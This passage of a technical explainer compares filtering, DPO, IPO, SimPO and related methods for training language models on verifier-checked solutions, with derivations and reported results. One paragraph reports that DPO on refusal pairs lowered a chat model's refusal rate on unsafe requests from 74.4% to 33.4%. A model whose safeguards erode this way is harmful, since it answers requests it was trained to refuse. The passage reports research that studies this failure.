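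But on the medical questions, Zhu and colleagues found that DFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 65.3% to 45.7%. They argue that the method keeps increasing the weight of whatever the model already assigns high probability, so the policy drifts and learns from a shrinking part of the data. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model brought the average to 65.9%, slightly above its original value.

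### STaR

The early experiments used plain filtering, without any of these weights. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in the following steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, such as ten for the commonsense questions, and have it write a rationale and an answer for each training problem.
2. Keep the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. Keep the rationale if it reaches that answer, but remove the hint from the training example.
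4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and use the result to start the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalisation. It uses failures only to identify the problems that need a hint, and never trains the model against a wrong solution.

On CommonsenseQA, which consists of five-way multiple-choice questions, STaR reached 72.5%, or 68.8% without rationalisation. GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly, and a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size scored 73.0%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning, and rationalisation hardly helped. After more than 30 rounds, the model was still training on less than 29% of the GSM8K problems. Rationalisation helped more with arithmetic, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% in a single round.

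Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 to get more accepted rationales made the models worse, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. Later researchers still moved to sampling many solutions per problem, usually without hints. The practice of restarting training from the original model has lasted longer. For example, *CUA-Master* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, describes retraining from the same base checkpoint in every round on all the verified attempts collected so far.

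### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The name RFT comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues removed solutions with a wrong answer or with arithmetic that failed a check in Python. They kept only one solution from each group that used the same list of equations. They added the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set, in one round.

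| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy after RFT | Correct samples per problem | Distinct equation lists per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model in the table produced the most correct samples but did not improve when trained on them. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted the training problems during the first fine-tuning and mostly repeated solutions it already knew. Keeping duplicate solutions gave similar accuracy to removing them, which also suggests that the number of different solutions matters more than the total.

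Sampling more from one model added few different solutions. Doubling the samples per problem from 50 to 100 raised LLaMA-7B's number of distinct equation lists only from 3.94 to 5.25. Combining solutions from four models with 7 and 13 billion parameters raised the number to 12.84 and LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. With solutions from all five models in the table, even LLaMA-33B improved, to 57.9%.

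### What filtering can't learn

When a model never solves a problem, its attempts provide no correct solution to train on. Giving the model a hint or using a stronger model can sometimes produce one.

The model learns to repeat what it already does when it solves a problem. Le Roux and colleagues argue that leaving out negative examples keeps the policy close to the sampling model and limits how much it can improve before a new pool of samples is needed. They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with and without the incorrect solutions. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than their method for using both. Much of the difference came from test problems that the model solved rarely or never.

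Training only on solutions that pass can also make the model lose correct solutions that happen to be missing from the sample. In the running example, ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no copy of B. The filtered pool would then contain only A, and training would make B less likely, along with the wrong solutions. That would be welcome here, but training can do the same to a rare method that is sound. It may also leave the model poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes this loss of calibration as often severe.

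More epochs on the same pool bring diminishing returns. Once the policy produces the passing solutions to a problem in the same proportions as the pool, it has nothing more to learn from them, and if the sample is small, it may memorise their exact wording. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, points out that plain filtering has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the number of training rounds limits how far the model moves.

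*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to giving every correct solution the same weight throughout training. It proposes weighting each correct solution by 1 minus the model's current probability of success, so the weight would be 0.7 at a success probability of 0.3 and 0.1 at 0.9. Training then focuses less on problems the model has already learned.

### The case for filtering

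Filtering remains attractive because it takes little compute and has few parts that can fail. It needs no pairs, no reference model and no coefficient for negative samples, and any program that can fine-tune a model can run it. For LLaMA-7B, Yuan and colleagues estimated that sampling the solutions took 10 GPU-hours and training on the combined set from all five models took 9, compared with 82,000 for the original pretraining.

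Filtering can also perform about as well as simple methods that use failures. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, DPO averaged 23.2% with 100,000 correct-incorrect pairs sampled from the same base model, slightly below filtering's 24.0%. The two methods used very different learning rates, so we can't tell from this result which is better, but the pairs gave no obvious advantage.

This stability has limits, because a loss can have a minimum and still lead to a bad model. When Zhu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-72B on medical questions with answers from an existing dataset, its average score fell from 72.9% to 33.8%. A model's own accepted solutions are safer in this respect because the model is already likely to generate them, which keeps the early updates moderate.

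Many developers now use filtering as a first stage. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes fine-tuning on correct attempts, from either a stronger model or the agent itself, as a common warm-up for research agents before online reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* also adds reinforcement learning after its filtering rounds, to get past a plateau in the agent's abilities.

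## Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions

DPO, the best-known method for training on pairs, has the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Its derivation assumes that the better of two answers sometimes loses the comparison. This is reasonable for human judges, but with a verifier the correct solution always wins, which changes the result of training.

### The target distribution

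The objective is a high expected reward from a policy that stays close to a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The first reason matters less when the verifier checks answers against a key.

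For a single problem, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing the objective by β gives $\log Z(x)$ minus the KL divergence of π from π*. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy can do as well as π*.

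With scores of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the probabilities of incorrect ones unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. In the running example at β = 1, the total probability of correct solutions goes from 0.30 to 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 before rescaling, and that of incorrect ones stays at 0.70. After rescaling, the probability of a correct solution is 0.82/1.52, or 0.54.

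| β | A (correct, sound) | B (correct, flawed) | C (common wrong) | D (rare wrong) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the filtering target, and a larger β gives a result only part of the way there. A stays twice as likely as B throughout.

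### The DPO loss

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible solution, which is far too many to add up for a real model. DPO avoids computing it. The first step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

At β = 1, for example, A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.58 and $\log Z(x)$ is 0.42, which add up to A's reward of 1.

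The second step is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. Both answers belong to the same problem, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels out of the difference. What remains is β times a quantity $h$, the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the two answers:

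$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The policy in training now takes the place of π*, and the loss is low when that policy gives a high probability to the choices recorded in the data:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

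The bracket combines two gradients with equal coefficients, one raising the log-probability of the correct solution and the other lowering that of the incorrect one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks towards 0 as $h$ grows. If the policy has shifted towards the incorrect solution, $h$ is negative and the weight is above 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's output could degenerate. The coefficient β scales every update and also determines how large $h$ must be before the pair has little effect. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 only when $h$ reaches about 29.

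As with a baseline, the failures can change the average direction of training only after the first step. In the running example's 21 pairs, wins minus losses equal 14 for A, 7 for B, −18 for C and −3 for D. These differences are proportional to the score changes in the first filtering step.

### When the correct solution always wins

A verifier's labels put the correct solution first in every pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a solution with a reward of 1 beats one with a reward of 0 in 73% of comparisons. If the incorrect solution won the other 27%, the DPO loss would be lowest at the KL target in the table. With the verifier's labels, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite value, because a win probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. Whatever the value of β, the loss approaches zero only as the probabilities of C and D vanish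 relative to those of A and B. No pair compares A with B, so the loss is equally low for any split of probability between them.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about human preferences and notes that the problem can arise even when the true preference is uncertain. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, a dataset with only a few comparisons may still show that answer winning every time. A separately trained reward model gives some protection, because in practice it underfits and its reward gaps stay finite, but DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

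They trace the problem to how DPO values an increase in the probability of winning. It works on the scale $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, where $q$ is that probability. On this scale, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91, and the scale has no upper limit. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses $q$ itself. Because $q$ can't exceed 1, the KL penalty keeps its force. The resulting loss is

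$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

IPO sets a definite target for the gap and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. If one of two answers always wins and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, DPO raises the winner's probability to 1 at any β, while IPO raises it to 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues ran a small simulation with three options, in which each pair appeared once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the overall winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

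In the running example, training with IPO on the verifier's pairs multiplies the odds of each correct solution against each incorrect one by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. This is the KL target with 2β in place of β, so IPO at β = 0.5 matches the KL target at β = 1 and gives a pass rate of 0.54. It also keeps A twice as likely as B.

That result depends on the pairs covering all four solutions. In a real pool, they cover very few of the possible texts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities in a pair but not the probability of either one. Both could become less likely while text outside the pool becomes more likely. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) raises a different concern, that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, however much the solutions differ in quality. This matters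 less with a verifier, since scores of 0 and 1 don't show how much better one solution is.

IPO has not outperformed DPO in practice, despite its better-defined end point. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared preference losses on chat tasks, and IPO scored 3.3 to 6.5 percentage points below DPO in all four set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges answers. One likely reason is that DPO runs usually stop long before they get near the end point. The runs in *SimPO*, for example, made a single pass over the data.

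This makes it important to choose when to stop training. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that a falling DPO loss need not mean better outputs, and that even the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide. For tasks with a verifier, a simple alternative is to periodically sample solutions to held-out problems and measure the pass rate.

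### Choosing the pairs

If 30 of 100 sampled solutions are correct, there are 2,100 possible pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so most recipes use only some of them. With graded scores, developers can pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, as Meng and colleagues did with five answers per prompt, scored by a reward model. When scores are only 0 or 1, many answers tie, so developers need another rule for choosing pairs.

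A simple rule is to pair the correct and incorrect solutions in order, restarting either list when it runs out, until the problem has a set number of pairs. In the running example, ten pairs would use each correct solution three or four times and each incorrect one once or twice.

Using a fixed number of pairs per problem also keeps problems with intermediate pass rates from dominating the training data. Every problem with at least one correct and one incorrect solution then counts equally. The drawback is that some solutions may have to be repeated. For example, thirty samples at a pass rate of 0.05 contain one or two correct solutions on average, and all of the problem's pairs would have to use them.

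Sometimes the pool contains few solutions to choose from. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection in which a teacher model had retried each problem until it succeeded. It paired each correct solution with one of the earlier failures on the same problem. Most problems with any failures had only one.

### SimPO

Meng and colleagues' own method, SimPO, removes the reference model and measures a solution by its average log-probability per token. Its loss is

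$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a solution and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead.

DPO's reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, but the trained model generates text using only its own probabilities. After DPO training, in about half of the training pairs that this reward ranked correctly, the rejected response still had a higher average log-probability than the preferred one.

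The loss averages log-probabilities over tokens because longer texts have lower total probabilities. Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, and an incorrect one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.3. The totals are −40 and −30, so the incorrect solution has the higher total even though the correct one has the higher average. A loss based on totals would raise the longer text's probability to compensate. In DPO, the reference model removes part of this effect, since it also assigns low totals to long texts.

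When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, one model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the score to 16.8%. DPO scored 15.1%. SimPO training also took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, because it doesn't run a reference model.

The margin γ doesn't solve the problem of verifier labels. The loss keeps falling after the winner's lead exceeds γ, so γ doesn't limit the lead as IPO's target gap does. SimPO also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift, and they acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

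They also found that accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell after training on general chat data in at least one set-up for almost every preference loss they tested. The exception was ORPO, which includes an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. The chat data may explain part of the drop, but ORPO's result suggests that the fine-tuning loss, which made training on pairs work for reasoning, also matters here.

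### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

In 2024, preference optimisation had a good record on chat and a poor one on reasoning. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed that with *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which trains on verifier-labelled pairs and adds a term for imitating the correct solution. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and worked with GSM8K as follows:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and mark each one by its final answer.
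2. Add the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that no problem is without a correct solution.
3. Make ten pairs per problem by going through the two lists in parallel. Drop problems without an incorrect solution and texts that are too long. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. Train on the pairs, with the current model as the reference.
5. Repeat with new samples from the updated model.

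The loss for each pair is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second term is the filtering loss, averaged over the tokens of the correct solution. Pang and colleagues tried several values of each coefficient and chose α = 1 and, for GSM8K, β = 0.1. They decided how long to train by measuring accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training set.

They ran the same procedure on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on the competition problems in MATH, without the human-written solutions in the case of ARC. These are the accuracies with one answer per problem:

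| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct halves of the pairs | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct halves, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, final round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

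On both sets of mathematics problems, plain DPO did worse than filtering, and on MATH it didn't improve the starting model. Adding the likelihood term raised the GSM8K result from 61.8% to 73.1% with the same pairs. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions beforehand didn't replace the likelihood term during preference training. DPO still reached only 60.3% after fine-tuning, and the combined loss reached 73.1% with or without that stage. Pang and colleagues link the term's benefit to the probability of the correct solutions, which fell under plain DPO on GSM8K and rose with the added term.

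*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference by saying that plain DPO teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones, but not necessarily to write the good ones. The formulas support this, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two solutions, while the added term depends on the probability of the correct one. Barla and colleagues also cite a proof that DPO with a fine-tuning term competes with any policy that the data cover well. Plain DPO can end up far worse than such a policy unless the data cover everything the model might write.

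The comparison with filtering is fair only for the first round. Filtering got one round of training, whereas the models in the last row of the table got four rounds on GSM8K and three on the other tests. When both methods had one round with the same correct solutions, training on the incorrect ones as well added 7.9 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. Extra data doesn't explain the GSM8K gain, since filtering with twice as many examples reached only 66.9%.

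In the running example, training on the incorrect solutions as well can't change the end point, because filtering alone already removes C and D. It may help a real model, which doesn't have a separate score for each solution, so training on one solution can also change the probability of others. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the correct solutions alone, the incorrect ones in the same pairs also became more likely, and stayed almost as likely as the correct ones. Training on the pairs widened the gap between their probabilities. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for filtering's weaker results, though they did not test it separately.

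Their results come from one model family and mostly from pairs that the model generated itself. They do not show whether the likelihood term is necessary for solutions from other models.

### Results on newer models

Plain DPO did slightly worse than filtering in Wu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the same base model for three epochs on 78,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, then trained it on 53,000 pairs. The model averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks after fine-tuning. Training on the pairs with either DPO or SimPO, without a likelihood term, raised the average to 47.2%.

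Only part of that gain came from the incorrect solutions. Fine-tuning on correct solutions for five epochs instead of three reached 45.8%, so pair training beat the longer fine-tuning by 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues also tuned the preference methods carefully on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

Their DPO runs show how β works in practice. They chose learning rates that made the first updates about equally large, and got these results on MATH-500:

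| β | Best accuracy | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80.9% | collapsed |
| 0.01 | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 78.3% | stable |

With the learning rate tuned separately for each β, 0.001 still scored higher than 0.01 (82.3% against 81.2%). SimPO showed a similar trade-off between stability and peak accuracy.

The length of the solutions may explain why such a small β worked best, because the gap $h$ is a sum over all tokens. At β = 0.1, a pair loses most of its weight when $h$ reaches about 29. If that change is spread over the 5,000 tokens of one long solution, it is only 0.006 per token, so the model's token probabilities have barely changed. At β = 0.001, the same loss of weight takes a change of about 0.6 per token, which allows the model to learn much more from the pair but also increases the risk of harmful changes.

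*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on larger models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using logic problems where a solver formally checks the reasoning. DPO improved average accuracy at all three sizes, but mainly by making the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. At 27 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in all four attempts rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the rate of verified correct reasoning rose by 4.6 points.

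DPO solved few problems that fine-tuning had missed. At 4 billion parameters, both versions of the model solved the same 7,213 of the test's 7,254 problems at least once. DPO alone solved another 25, and fine-tuning alone solved another 8. Fine-tuning had missed only 33 problems, so DPO could not have added more than that. A harder test might show a larger difference in either direction.

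## How penalising a wrong solution affects the others

When training makes a wrong solution less likely, the other solutions together gain the probability it loses. But every correct solution can still become less likely, because of softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose, as before, that the model in the running example has one adjustable score $z$ per solution and that a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

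$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient of $\log\pi(v)$ is $1-\pi(v)$ for the score of $v$ itself and $-\pi(j)$ for the score of any other solution $j$. A unit step that lowers $\log\pi(v)$ therefore changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_v = -(1-\pi(v)), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\pi(j)$$

Every other score rises by that solution's own probability, so the solutions that were already likely get the biggest increases. One such step on C, the common mistake, has a very different result from one on D, the rare mistake:

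| Solution | Before | After penalising C | After penalising D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, sound) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| B (correct, flawed) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| C (common wrong) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| D (rare wrong) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Penalising D lowers the pass rate because it raises C's score by 0.60 and A's by only 0.20. C gains more probability than D loses, and the difference comes from A and B.

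For small steps, penalising $v$ makes another solution $i$ more likely only if

$$\pi(i)+\pi(v) > \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two samples are the same solution, which is 0.42 here. C's probability alone is above 0.42, so penalising C raises the probability of every other solution. When the step penalises D, the left-hand side is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Both values are below 0.42, so A and B lose probability.

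The harm in this example depends on the most likely solution being wrong. If A and C swapped probabilities, penalising D would raise the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.81. But most failures in a pool come from problems the model usually fails, where the most likely solution is often wrong.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a simple softmax classifier, penalising one class always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely remaining class. The effect on the other classes depends on the starting distribution, which they illustrate with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly. When a few classes dominated, penalising the top one raised the other likely classes and hardly changed the rest. Penalising a class with a probability of roughly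 1 in 100,000 instead raised the top class sharply and lowered all the others, including some that had been fairly likely.

### Failures the model no longer makes

A real language model applies a softmax at every token, so the same arithmetic holds at each position in a solution. If a token in a wrong solution has probability 0.99, penalising it lowers its score by only 0.01. If it has probability 0.01, its score falls by 0.99, and most of the gain goes to the token that was already most likely at that position. The unlikely tokens in a wrong solution therefore cause most of the squeezing.

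A model that trains on its own fresh samples is partly protected from this, because it seldom samples a solution it considers unlikely. In the running example, ten samples contain six copies of C and one of D, and the benefit of penalising C six times outweighs the harm of penalising D once. Le Roux and colleagues give the same explanation for why negative rewards are much less destructive in on-policy training.

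A fixed pool removes the protection. Once training has made C rare, the pool still contains six copies of it, so each further step penalises a mistake the model has nearly stopped making. A pool from another model may contain wrong solutions that the model being trained rarely produces even at the start.

DPO's weighting of pairs gives little protection against squeezing. With β = 0.1, a pair keeps over half its initial weight even after the wrong solution has become 22,000 times less likely, if the correct solution's probability hasn't changed. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to this weakness. It finds that the weighting often fails to suppress the gradient from wrong responses that the model already rejects easily.

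### DPO controls only a difference

The DPO loss can fall even when both solutions become less likely. Suppose training changes the log-probability of a correct solution from −10 to −14 and that of a wrong one from −12 to −22. The gap widens by 6, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(0.6) = 0.44$, although the correct solution is now $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely. The loss would be the same if the correct solution had risen from −10 to −4 and the wrong one had stayed at −12.

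This fall can't happen in the four-solution example if the model trains on a single pair. For the pair A over C, the two gradients sum to +1 for A's score, −1 for C's and zero for the others. A small step then raises A's log-probability in proportion to $1-\pi(A)+\pi(C)$, which is always positive. In a real model, the correct solution's probability can still fall because solutions are sequences of tokens whose probabilities depend on the same parameters.

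### Shared tokens and similar representations

A correct solution might contain "3 × 4 = 12, so the total is 17" and a wrong one "3 × 4 = 13, so the total is 18", with identical text up to the equals sign. The two halves of the DPO gradient cancel exactly on that shared text, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises the correct steps in it.

After the two solutions diverge, the model predicts each token from a different context, so the softmax terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate here, but the contexts are still very similar. If both solutions contain the words "so the total is", DPO rewards those words in the correct one and penalises them in the wrong one. A step that makes them less likely after the wrong number will also tend to make them less likely after the right one.

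Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out how the effect of penalising a response depends on the model's internal vectors. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. A language model summarises each context as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding.

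A made-up example with single numbers in place of vectors shows what can go wrong. The words "Yes", "No" and "Never" have the numbers +2, −2 and −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the context's number, because the difference between the two words' numbers is −2 − (−3) = +1. If the word numbers stay fixed, each unit of increase changes the score of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −3. "No" falls less than "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is the only word whose score rises.

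Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and each response was a single token. In every case they tabulated, the preferred token's probability fell, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

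For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters as well. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response and $H^-$ the same sum for the other one. Razin and colleagues' centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. To test this prediction, the pairs in a chat dataset were ranked by score, and separate subsets of 512 were used for training. Training on higher-scoring subsets reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on low-scoring subsets increased it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the reductions.

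"Unintentional Unalignment" also showed that likelihood displacement can make a model less safe. Chat models were trained with DPO to prefer refusals, using two sampled responses to each unsafe request. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO penalised one of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores, meaning that their embeddings were less similar. Verifier-labelled pairs are more like these mixed pairs, since one solution is marked correct and the other wrong, but two solutions that differ in one number may still have very similar embeddings.

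### Where the probability went in larger experiments

Ren and Sutherland investigated where the missing probability went in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from a chat dataset and regularly measured the log-probabilities of other responses to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other prompts and random sentences. Nearly all of these became less likely, as did the preferred response.

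The exception was the most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself by less, from −130 to −90. Longer fine-tuning before DPO made the subsequent falls faster, which fits the theory, since it makes the model's distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

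These experiments used chat data, but similar problems occur in mathematics. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and traces what he calls lazy likelihood displacement to certain tokens that training should not penalise, even though they appear in incorrect solutions. A method based on this finding raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

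*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an argument that DPO inevitably makes the preferred response less likely, but the argument doesn't establish this. It relies on the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's outputs, which equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. That average includes the wrong solutions, so it can be negative even when the correct ones become more likely. At the KL target for β = 1 in the running example, the log-probabilities of A and B rise by 0.58 and those of C and D fall by 0.42, and the average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is −0.12.

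The argument does hold in one case, when filtering has already trained the reference model to produce correct solutions in exactly the same proportions as the pool. Any further change to the policy then lowers the average log-probability of those solutions, so we should expect a small fall after thorough fine-tuning.

### When a fall is harmless

The stored correct solution is only one of many texts that would pass the verifier. In the arithmetic example, it had a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, before training, so losing it entirely would hardly change the pass rate. The pass rate depends on the total probability of all correct solutions to the problem, which can rise even when the probability of a particular one falls.

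Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that a slight fall in the likelihood of the better responses can even help. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third preference loss, and compared their outputs with those of other models on 433 varied prompts. Neither a higher likelihood for the better responses nor a wider gap in likelihood between better and worse responses reliably improved outputs. Models that gave the better responses a slightly lower likelihood tended to write more varied text and do better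 on new prompts, while those that gave them a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better.

This is good evidence against keeping the likelihood as high as possible. It doesn't show that a falling likelihood is harmless when training on checked solutions, because a reward model judged the outputs and only some of the prompts involved reasoning or code. Two other results suggest caution. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response itself, so the model wasn't just moving to other wordings of the same answer. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, plain DPO's lower accuracy came with falling probabilities for correct solutions.

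### Signs in the training logs

A log that contains only the loss and the gap can't reveal displacement, because both improve while it happens. The average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect solutions need separate curves, ideally on held-out problems. Several patterns then deserve attention:

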